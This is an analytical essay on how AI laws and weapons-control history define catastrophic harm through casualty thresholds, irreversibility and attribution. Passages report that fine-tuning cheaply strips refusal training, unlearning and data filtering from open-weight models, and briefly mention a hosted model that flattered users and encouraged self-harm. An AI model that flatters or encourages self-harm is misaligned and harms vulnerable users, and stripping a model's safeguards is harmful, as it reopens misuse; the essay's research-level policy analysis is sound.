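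### Where the figure of fifty came from

The casualty threshold has varied considerably between bills. California's first attempt, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, as the military definitions of WMD had done. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or that cost $1 billion or more, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). A second Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, also used 100, a different figure from the one in the first Illinois bill.

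| Text | People | Property | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | Vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Replaced by amendment |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
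| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Act (2026) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |

New York lowered its threshold from 100 people to 50 during negotiations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's, and that she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a version that used much of the Californian wording. The lower figure seems to have come with that wording. Aligning the two laws is a sensible way to spare companies from meeting different standards in different states, but it doesn't show that harm becomes catastrophic at 50.

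California has no regular process for correcting the figure either. Its Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but that duty doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office may recommend changes to any part of its law in annual reports, which begin in 2028.

The threshold is low, but it suits these laws, which require the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and don't ban models that pose them. According to the committee's analysis, California's bill sets no particular standard for what developers publish. The highest civil penalty in California is $1 million. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A duty to write a report can reasonably start at a level of harm far below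 the one that would justify an international ban or a life sentence. "More than 50 people" should therefore not be read as a modern answer to the question that the UN commission left open in 1948, although both texts deal with the gravest harms their drafters had in mind.

### The European code has no death toll

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), an appendix to the code singles out four kinds of risk for particular attention: CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

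Signatories to the code set their own "systemic risk tiers", defined mainly by what a model can do, and their own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The code doesn't set a number of deaths or dollars. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must describe and justify the tiers and criteria in a framework and notify the EU's AI Office of it. Where the appendix is unclear, they should read it in light of the probability and severity of harm, the two parts of the Act's definition of risk.

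In a press release that ASIS International quotes, the European Commission gives "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" as an example of a systemic risk. This example is more about the probability of an attack than its scale. Lower barriers mean that more people try to develop such weapons or that more of them succeed, but not necessarily that any one attack kills more people. Capability evaluations are much better suited to measuring lower barriers than to estimating a death toll. However, two companies could set different tiers for the same danger, and an outsider would have no common figure for comparing them.

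### A scale with five levels

A graded scale avoids the need for a single cut-off. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, participants answer a survey over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030.

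Harm could qualify for each level in more than one way. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm meant up to 1 million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than 1 million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or damage to civilisation that cannot be measured in money, such as the global collapse of democracy.

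On this scale, an incident that seriously injured 51 people would rate as "substantial", two levels below "catastrophic", but it would meet California's definition of catastrophic risk. A loss of just over $1 billion, which would meet the state's other threshold, would rate as "severe". California and the study use "catastrophic" for death tolls that may differ by a factor of 20,000.

The exchange rate between lives and money also differs. A law that sets alternative thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in damage equates each person with $20 million. A scale that pairs 1 million deaths with $100 billion equates each death with $100,000. Both rates are unintended results of pairing the two thresholds. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their markers may not be equivalent, and suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover might belong nearer to 100 million deaths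 than to 1 million.

If governments and companies carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. For AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes weapons development and cyber offence, the average estimate was 21.5 per cent. These percentages cover financial losses as well as deaths, so an expert who expected a $100 billion loss and no deaths would have given the same answer as one who expected a million deaths. According to the paper, participants may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture, and the percentages summarise what experts believe rather than measured frequencies.

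Dangerous capabilities had an average severity score of 3.49 out of 5 in the study, but this average can't be converted into an expected number of deaths, because one step on the scale can multiply the deaths by ten thousand. Respondents' estimates of how likely each level of harm was are more useful, because they keep severity and likelihood separate.

### How a risk can quadruple while severity stays the same

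An invented example shows why that separation matters. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to carry out a biological attack, that 0.5 per cent of attempts succeed, and that each success kills 1,000 people. If $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ the chance that each succeeds and $D$ the deaths per success, the expected number of deaths a year is

$$E = N \times p \times D = 20 \times 0.005 \times 1{,}000 = 100 .$$

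Now a new AI model raises the success rate to 2 per cent and changes nothing else. Expected deaths rise to $20 \times 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 400$ a year. Each successful attack still kills 1,000 people. In both cases nobody dies in most years, but the chance of at least one successful attack in a given year rises from about 10 per cent to about 33 per cent.

AI could produce the same fourfold increase by other means.

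| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 20 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 100 |
| More attempts succeed | 20 | 2% | 1,000 | 400 |
| More groups try | 80 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 400 |
| Each attack is deadlier | 20 | 0.5% | 4,000 | 400 |

The 1948 clause on future weapons concerns destructive effect, which only the last row changes. The thresholds of 25, 100 and 1,000 also concern the size of an attack. In the example, every successful attack already exceeded all three, as well as the Californian figure of 50, before the model existed.

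An uplift test, by contrast, measures something like the success rate. Researchers recruit the volunteers and tell them to try, so the test can't detect whether a model would lead more people to attempt an attack. It also can't measure deaths per attack when the volunteers work with a harmless substitute. A rise in the success rate from 0.5 to 2 per cent would be hard to detect directly, because researchers would need roughly 850 volunteers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. With 20 in each group, the most likely outcome is that nobody succeeds in either. This is one reason testers choose easier tasks, at which beginners succeed often enough for a difference to show.

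There is a sound case for keeping a minimum severity in the law rather than replacing it with expected deaths, as long as lawmakers don't expect the minimum to reflect improvements in a chatbot. Using expected deaths would let test results count directly, and it would match the advice of ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that Saeri and colleagues cite, to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. But nobody knows how many groups attempt such attacks in secret, and an error in that number changes the estimate proportionally. If there were 2 attempts instead of 20, the model in the example would add 30 expected deaths a year instead of 300. Expected deaths also treat 400 separate killings as equal to one attack that kills 400, even though a hospital or a government would treat them differently.

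In the American laws, a test result would bear on the wording that accompanies the numerical threshold. If a model raised an attacker's chance of success from 0.5% to 2%, the chance would have quadrupled, and a court could well find that the model would "materially contribute" to the deaths. The same change is a rise of 1.5 percentage points, which sounds much less material. None of the three laws specifies whether to use the relative or the absolute increase, or how large it must be.

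## Irreversibility: harm that cannot be undone or recalled

The American thresholds count people and dollars, and they don't distinguish losses that can be repaired from those that cannot. "Irreversible" can mean three things. Some damage cannot be repaired, as when soil stays poisonous for decades. A release can also be impossible to recall, as when an infection escapes and keeps spreading. Finally, knowledge can be impossible to withdraw because too many people have copies of it.

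A weapon that can't be recalled, information that can't be withdrawn, and damage that can't be repaired can each occur without the others. Nobody can call back an artillery shell in flight, but a builder can repair the wall it hits. Nobody can withdraw a published recipe for a poison, though it may never hurt anyone. Death is always irreversible, so a criterion that counted deaths as irreparable damage would cover every rifle. The criterion can separate some weapons from others only if it is limited to damage that survivors have to live with, such as land they can't use.

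### Damage that lasts

The arms treaty that comes closest to a rule about lasting damage is the Environmental Modification Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1976. Its members promise not to manipulate natural processes as a weapon against one another, for instance by setting off an earthquake, if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators agreed on definitions of these words, which appear in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987):

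- "widespread" means an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres;
- "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season;
- "severe" means that people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other assets suffer significant disruption or harm.

According to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, these definitions are part of the negotiating record but not of the treaty. States still rely on them. Argentina refused to accept the draft in 1976, partly because of the definitions, but when it joined in 1987 it declared that it would interpret the treaty according to them.

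None of the three conditions requires permanence. Damage lasting a season can meet one of them, and because the conditions are alternatives, a severe shock that lasts one afternoon is also enough. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) uses similar words but joins them with "and". Jarose reports in *A Sleeping Giant* that the Protocol's drafting records put "long-term" at a decade or more and treat the battlefield destruction in France in the First World War as outside the ban. Both texts rely on duration, which lawyers can measure, rather than on whether the damage can ever be repaired, which depends on what future engineers invent and what future governments will pay for.

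Gruinard, a Scottish island of about two square kilometres, shows how hard it is to predict whether harm can be undone. British scientists contaminated it with anthrax in field trials in 1942 and 1943, and the government closed it to the public. In 1986, a defence minister told Parliament that the ministry had devised a way to clean the infected ground with formaldehyde in seawater (Hansard, 1986). By then, activists calling themselves Dark Harvest had drawn press attention to the island. Popular Science reports that workers also removed the topsoil, and that by 1990 the government had declared the island free of anthrax and taken down the last warning signs.

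The contamination lasted about 47 years, long enough to seem permanent, but ended within about four years of the decision to remove it. It lasted far longer than the environmental treaty's definition of long-lasting requires, but covered far too small an area to count as widespread. Because Additional Protocol I joins its criteria with "and", the small area alone would rule it out. The clean-up doesn't show that a government could do the same for a city, where buildings cover the ground and residents need to return home.

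The environmental treaty is also weak evidence that lasting damage leads to strict control. It bans hostile use of the techniques but not their development, and critics quoted by Jarose call it a "toothless tiger" because states never turned artificially triggered natural disasters into weapons.

### Releases that spread by themselves

The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969), written by fourteen experts for the Secretary-General, uses "controllability" to mean how well a weapon's user can predict the extent and nature of the damage. The experts judged biological agents less controllable than chemical ones because travellers, migratory birds and other animals can carry some of them far from the place of attack. Chemical agents do not multiply, and most disperse, but the experts did not regard them as fully controllable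 because a persistent chemical that reached groundwater could spread for hundreds of kilometres. Their extreme example was the insecticide DDT, which scientists had found in Antarctic penguins.

Even among biological agents, the hardest to recall are not always the hardest to clean up. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so it stayed on Gruinard Island, where it persisted for decades. Smallpox passes easily between people and could reach another continent within days of a release, but vaccination teams ended its natural spread worldwide by 1977, after a campaign of more than a decade.

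### A reason for control, but not a condition

President Richard Nixon's decision of 25 November 1969 is the best evidence that uncontrolled spread influenced policy. In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he warned that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might affect the health of future generations. He gave this as the reason for treating weapons that could spread by themselves more strictly than chemical weapons. The United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, but promised only that it would never use chemical weapons first.

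In the rules that states then wrote, irreversibility was neither necessary for control nor enough to bring it about. The Biological Weapons Convention covers anthrax as fully as smallpox. It also covers toxins, which the UN experts had classed as chemicals because toxins do not multiply. In 1993 states banned chemical weapons outright, although most chemical agents disperse. The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction does not mention persistence or spread. DDT travelled as far as any weapon could, but nobody listed it as a weapon.

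It was also one of several reasons. The UN experts warned that nobody could predict how long the effects of large-scale use would last, and that any country could acquire such weapons. U Thant stressed that small laboratories could make them cheaply and secretly.

The leaders who met in 1945 held back industrial details of atomic energy until safeguards existed, which makes sense only if disclosed knowledge cannot be withdrawn. That concern affected how governments guarded nuclear technology, but it did not determine which weapons they classed as weapons of mass destruction.

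### Withdrawing a model, recalling its weights, patching a flaw

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights (the trained parameters) of gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than 3 million downloads a month from one website. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

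In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the order worked because the company still controlled them. But withdrawing a model can't take back answers that users have already saved, or stop someone who has stolen the weights from using them.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) allows developers to publish a model's weights in full only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and versions that users have altered. It requires them to suspend release if the model crosses a red line. If they discover the danger only after publication, their remaining options are what the framework calls "ecosystem-level responses", which might include asking websites to remove copies or strengthening defences elsewhere.

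Software flaws are easier to fix than gaps in people's immunity. Once a company knows of a flaw, it can issue a patch, though customers have to install it. The NotPetya attack of 2017 exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months before. A published model that is good at finding flaws cannot be recalled, but defenders can run the same model and repair the flaws it finds. A new vaccine takes months at best, and people then have to receive it. Releasing a model irrevocably is therefore more worrying if its dangerous skill is in biology than if it is in cyber attack, provided that those defending software act quickly.

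Capability evaluations do not normally measure whether a model's release can be reversed. A model gets the same score on a biology test whether its developer hosts it or publishes its weights. A legal class based only on test scores would therefore treat hosted and published models alike, although the developer can correct a mistake only if it hosts the model.

### Whether dangerous knowledge can be removed

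Publishing weights would matter less if developers could first permanently remove the dangerous knowledge, but the usual safeguards don't do this. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests or try to make them "unlearn" a subject. Users can reverse both through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. Casper and colleagues find that the best of these defences fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside teams attack them. Each step is one round of adjustments to the parameters, so several hundred take very little computing.

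Leaving the material out of the original training data works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers removed text on dual-use biology before training. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Although this is a large improvement in the number of steps, it adds little to an attacker's costs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the safeguard for less than $100.

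Maiwald and colleagues also tested the method on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others without viral proteins. They measured how well each model handled viral and other proteins.

On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins between the smallest and largest size, but 99% as much on other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned filtered models on the missing proteins. Even in the most expensive case, full recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, at a cost of $47 to $79.

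Restoring the model with 3 billion parameters took roughly three to six times as much computation as restoring the one with 650 million. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, a model a hundred times larger would cost about $5,000 to $8,000 to restore, which a small group could still afford. Nobody has tested that extrapolation. The study was also limited to one family of models, with a single training run for each version, and it excluded the cost of finding the data. Its scores measure skill with viral proteins, which is only a proxy for the ability to cause harm.

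Filtering can also fail without any further training. Casper and colleagues report that a language model whose training data had been filtered to exclude biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. On present evidence, developers can make dangerous knowledge harder to recover from a published model, but they can't remove it permanently. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them, though most of the relevant data for proteins is already public.

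### Acting before the harm occurs

If a developer can't take a release back, it has full control only until it releases the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every precaution before publication therefore matters more. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and argues that developers must not release a model if they can't do so safely.

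Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 units a year for five years and then become obsolete. There is a 10% chance that it would also cause harm worth 40 units a year. The developer can test it privately for six months, with no harm or benefit in the meantime.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Host the model today and withdraw it after six months if it proves harmful | $0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times (5 - 20) = 43.5$ |
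| Test for six months, then publish the weights only if the model is safe | $0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$ |
| Publish the weights today | $50 - 0.1 \times 200 = 30$ |
| Test for six months, learn nothing, then publish the weights | $45 - 0.1 \times 180 = 27$ |

Publishing today is better than never publishing, since 30 is more than zero, but testing first is better still. If the developer can withdraw the model, releasing it at once is better than waiting. The danger is the same in both cases, so the case for delay comes from the inability to recall the weights. It also depends on the tests finding something, because a developer that waits six months and learns nothing has only postponed the benefits.

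A useful test of an open-weight model would have to include what happens when users fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. They favour staged release, in which a limited group uses a model before everyone can download it, because the developer can still change its mind at that stage.

One objection to this criterion is that every publication is irreversible. Textbooks and journal articles can't be recalled either, and a rule against irrevocable acts would stop most of science. While preparing a study of chemical and biological warfare around 1970, the peace research institute SIPRI considered whether publishing it would help the weapons spread. It decided that the benefit of better public debate outweighed that risk, partly because "Governments find things out for themselves". This reasoning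 is good where governments are the main worry, but weaker for terrorists without a state's laboratories.

Maiwald and colleagues published their finding that filtering can be undone with few resources, because others need to know that the safeguard is weak. They withheld the trained models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code.

The objection shows that irreversibility should not be a criterion by itself. If the possible harm in the example were zero, publishing at once would be the best choice, even though it could not be undone. Permanence matters in proportion to the harm it prolongs, so the argument for acting early requires separate evidence that the harm is likely and large. Permanence can also be an advantage, because researchers who have downloaded a model can keep studying it after its developer loses interest or a government objects. Casper and colleagues note that the release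 of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a system close to the frontier.

A developer that keeps its model closed also can't stop a rival from openly releasing a similar one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that is right, one company's restraint may delay open release by less than a year, which is useful mainly if others spend that time preparing defences.

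## Attribution: how hard it is to tell who did it

When a government can't prevent an attack or undo its effects, it can still threaten to punish the attacker, but only if it can find out who that was. Attribution means working out whether the event was deliberate and who was responsible, and proving it to people who have no reason to take the accuser's word.

Investigators can answer one of these questions and fail at another. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food in Oregon restaurants with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among kitchen staff. They learned that the outbreak was deliberate only a year later, when Rajneesh accused his own aides. In other cases, a government knows from an intercepted call who ordered an attack but can't publish the evidence without losing its source.

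### Why an unknown attacker is a problem

The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction doesn't mention attribution. Strategists care about it anyway, because deterrence by punishment requires someone to punish.

Suppose an attacker expects to gain $G$ from an attack and to lose $L$ if the victim retaliates. Let $q$ be the chance of retaliation if it attacks, and $q_0$ the chance that it suffers the same retaliation for someone else's attack if it does nothing. The threat deters it when

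$$(q - q_0) \times L > G .$$

Consider a country that would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 if the victim retaliated. If the chance of retaliation is 50%, and the country runs no risk of being falsely blamed when it doesn't attack, its expected loss from attacking is 25, so attacking isn't worth it. But if the victim tends to suspect that country and would have blamed it 35% of the time anyway, attacking raises its risk by only 15 percentage points. The added expected loss is 7.5, which is less than the gain, so attacking is worth it. False accusations are unjust, and they also weaken deterrence. Attribution makes little difference to attackers who plan to claim responsibility or expect to die.

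Treaties also depend on attribution, since a ban is hard to enforce if nobody can prove a breach. A state that suspects a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the Security Council, but the convention has no inspectors of its own, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

### Two outbreaks of anthrax

Anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies believed that a military laboratory had accidentally released spores. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* documents the investigations that the biologist Matthew Meselson led there in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther along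 the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. In November 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak, the team published its conclusion that the site was the source.

Nobody had attacked Sverdlovsk, so the legal question was whether the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. The map of victims disproved the official explanation but didn't settle that question, because the convention allows work on vaccines and a Russian general said the site had been developing a vaccine.

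Investigators of the 2001 American anthrax letters could tell at once that someone had acted deliberately, but they took more than eight years to identify the sender. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the FBI spent 600,000 working hours on the case, interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses and used 29 laboratories. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army research institute, had acted alone. Ivins had died in July 2008, so no court tested the evidence. Investigators had earlier focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whose lawsuit the government settled in 2008 for several million dollars.

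The scientific case rested largely on a flask of spores at Ivins's institute. Several mutations in the letter material also appeared in the flask. The National Research Council found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove it, and that the link was weaker than the Justice Department had stated. Some of the mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI hadn't examined rigorously. The council also couldn't tell how skilled the sender was, or whether preparing the spores had taken days or months.

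The review's main finding was that the available science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The reviewers considered only the science, not the ordinary detective work, and offered no view on anyone's guilt, so their doubts don't clear Ivins.

Nobody had genetically engineered the bacterium in either case, so even a perfect test for genetic engineering would have found nothing. The National Research Council confirmed the absence of engineering for the letters. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, found no sign of it in bacterial DNA recovered from the Soviet victims' tissue.

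### Chemical attacks in Syria

In Syria the obstacles were more political than scientific. The OPCW's fact-finding mission could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons, but its mandate didn't allow it to say who (Human Rights Watch, 2017). In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify those responsible.

On 26 October 2017, the joint investigators reported that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun that April. Russia had vetoed the renewal of their mandate two days earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Panel Cites Syrian Regime in Sarin Attack*. UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* reports that another attempt to renew it failed in November. It also notes that the investigators had held Islamic State responsible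 for a mustard gas attack in 2016, so they had not blamed only the Syrian government.

In June 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of which has a veto, gave the OPCW the power to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Its new team began work a year later. The reports listed by OPCW (2026) show how long the team took to reach its findings.

| Place | Attack | Report on who was responsible | Delay |
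|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | 12 April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma | 7 April 2018 | 27 January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Marea | 1 September 2015 | 22 February 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
| Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | 21 January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

These delays overstate the technical difficulty, because the team did not start investigating some attacks until years after they happened. At Kafr Zeita, the fact-finding mission reported in January 2022 that someone had probably used a chemical weapon. The team that identifies attackers investigated from March 2024 to December 2025, reviewing more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine, injuring 35 people the team could name and affecting dozens more.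 Syria cooperated with the team for the first time in this investigation, and only after President Bashar al-Assad had fled the country in December 2024.

The standard of proof was "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than a criminal court would require. OPCW says the team can't assign criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state broke the convention. Identifying an air force also doesn't establish which individuals to charge. Abdulghany (2026) argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that Syrian prosecutors should charge a detainee over chemical weapons only when they can tie the charge to a particular attack and support it with evidence.

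### Tracing a bomb

Nuclear forensics is the study of radioactive material to find out where it came from. The mix of isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass) in uranium or plutonium depends on how it was made. After an explosion, the debris shows which of the two metals fuelled the bomb and gives clues to its design. If material is seized before it is used, its impurities can point to a particular mine, reactor or processing plant. Analysts compare their results with reference samples and records.

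The method had an early success. The Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific within days, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

Nuclear forensics doesn't always work. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. Without conclusive debris, American officials and scientists disagreed about whether it was a bomb, and no government has admitted to a test. If terrorists exploded a stolen weapon, its debris might identify the country that made the material but not the thieves. Governments also keep many of the reference samples secret, so there is no public success rate.

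Nuclear attacks can be traced in large part because only nine states have nuclear weapons and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes. Investigators of a biological attack would have to consider far more laboratories and might have no launch to observe.

### Tracing an engineered organism

Public test results exist for biology, where investigators of an unfamiliar microbe must first find out whether anyone has altered it. *Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler, Bader and colleagues, 2024) describes a blinded test of detection software on 100 samples, 60 of which contained inserted DNA. The software flagged 37 of the 60 (62%) and wrongly flagged two of the other 40. When human experts reviewed the software's raw findings instead, they caught slightly more of the engineered samples but raised four times as many false alarms and took five days instead of two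 hours.

A false alarm rate of 5% is low for investigating one suspicious outbreak but high for routine monitoring. If 10 of 10,000 samples were engineered, the software would correctly flag about 6 and wrongly flag about 500, so only around one alarm in 80 would be real.

Software that tries to identify the designer relies on the habits of individual laboratories. Genetic engineers can often reach the same result in several ways, and their choices form a pattern. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* reports that machine learning accuracy on this task rose from 48% in 2018 to 70% in 2020. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to match plasmids with the laboratories that had deposited them in a public repository. Plasmids are small, usually circular pieces of DNA that researchers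 use to carry genes. Competitors had 1,314 possible answers, including a single category for all small laboratories.

The winning team's first guess was right 81.9% of the time, and its top ten guesses included the right answer 94.9% of the time. Averaging the predictions of the four prizewinners raised first-guess accuracy to 83.1%, but the combined model needed a list of 177 candidates to include the right answer 99% of the time. Such predictions would help investigators decide where to look, but they wouldn't be enough to convict anyone.

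The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. For three of the four prizewinners, it differed from their actual success rate by an average of 23.5 percentage points. A court or a foreign government would need to know how far to trust a match, and the model's stated confidence would be misleading.

Crook and colleagues call their task a highly simplified version of the real problem. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) explains that systems trained mainly on plasmids will have limited accuracy at best on dangerous microbes, because there are too few public examples of engineered ones. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes are missing from the repository, and a secret weapons laboratory would be missing from any database. A partial remedy is to predict the country instead of the laboratory, which a 2020 system did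 for plasmids with more than 75% accuracy across 33 countries. Such a prediction would be useful to diplomats but might cast suspicion on every laboratory in the country.

Attackers can also plant false clues, and some changes to an organism leave no detectable trace. The accuracy on real engineered pathogens is therefore unknown, and the 83% score from a favourable test is not a reliable estimate of it.

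### The Binance theft

Investigators can attribute cyber attacks much faster. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October, two days after the theft. Greig (2026) adds in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI named the hacking group TraderTraitor and published a list of the cryptocurrency addresses where the group was storing the money.

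Attribution was probably easier because American agencies had followed the group through earlier thefts, and because the thieves had to move what they stole through a public ledger before they could spend it. Neither would help identify a new group that only wanted to destroy data.

The speed of the accusation is also little evidence that outsiders can verify it. Anyone can follow money from the listed addresses, but an address doesn't show who controls it. Outsiders still have to trust the FBI on that, as they would have to trust a spy agency's account of a chemical attack. The FBI's accusation, made two days after the theft, also served a different purpose from a finding made nine years after a chlorine attack. The FBI wanted exchanges to block the stolen funds while they were still moving, so it couldn't wait for evidence fit for a trial.

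Other cyber attacks have taken longer to attribute. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia's military for NotPetya more than seven months after the attack. In February 2018, hackers disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software containing false clues that pointed to North Korea. American prosecutors charged Russian officers over the attack in October 2020.

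### Whether it belongs among the criteria

The case for making attribution a criterion is that an untraceable weapon weakens deterrence. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) states that reliably identifying the designers of engineered organisms "would deter misuse". That is plausible for a state with cities and an economy to lose, but less so for a terrorist group. The accuracy scores from the paper and the later competition do not measure whether anyone was deterred.

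History offers little support for using difficulty of attribution as a criterion. Nuclear weapons are easier to trace than biological ones, yet inspectors watch nuclear material more closely. Cyber attacks have often been hard to trace, but governments have never listed them as weapons of mass destruction. Many car bombings go unclaimed and are still classed as conventional attacks.

The same weapon can also be easy to attribute in one attack and hard in another. Japanese police raided Aum Shinrikyo's premises two days after the sect released sarin in Tokyo, but investigators took more than six months to hold the Syrian government responsible for the sarin at Khan Sheikhoun. The speed of attribution depended on who controlled the evidence and what investigators already knew about the suspects. A legal class based on traceability would have to include or exclude the same chemical depending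 on who used it and where.

Attribution matters more for choosing the type of control. If a government can usually find offenders, it can let many people handle a dangerous technology and punish those who misuse it. If it can't, it has to rely more on restricting access in advance. This is a reason to guard certain biological materials and tools closely, if they could do enough harm to justify the restrictions.

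### What a test of an AI model could measure

An AI model could make attribution harder by helping an attacker avoid detection. To score this without publishing concealment methods, testers could give a model questions about concealment, have cleared specialists grade the answers, and release only the average grade. Amazon has scored evasion in a similar way. To measure uplift, testers would have to ask volunteers the same questions with and without the model.

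A more direct test would measure how much a model hinders investigators. Researchers could ask volunteers to design harmless plasmids, with or without a model's help in disguising who made them, and run the best tracing software on both sets. If the software identified the makers of 83% of the ordinary designs but only 60% of the disguised ones, the model would have reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points. That number would be closer to the strategists' concern than a grade for an essay on concealment. It would not account for witnesses, purchases or phone records, which may matter more than DNA in a real case, and it would go out of date whenever someone improved the tracing software.

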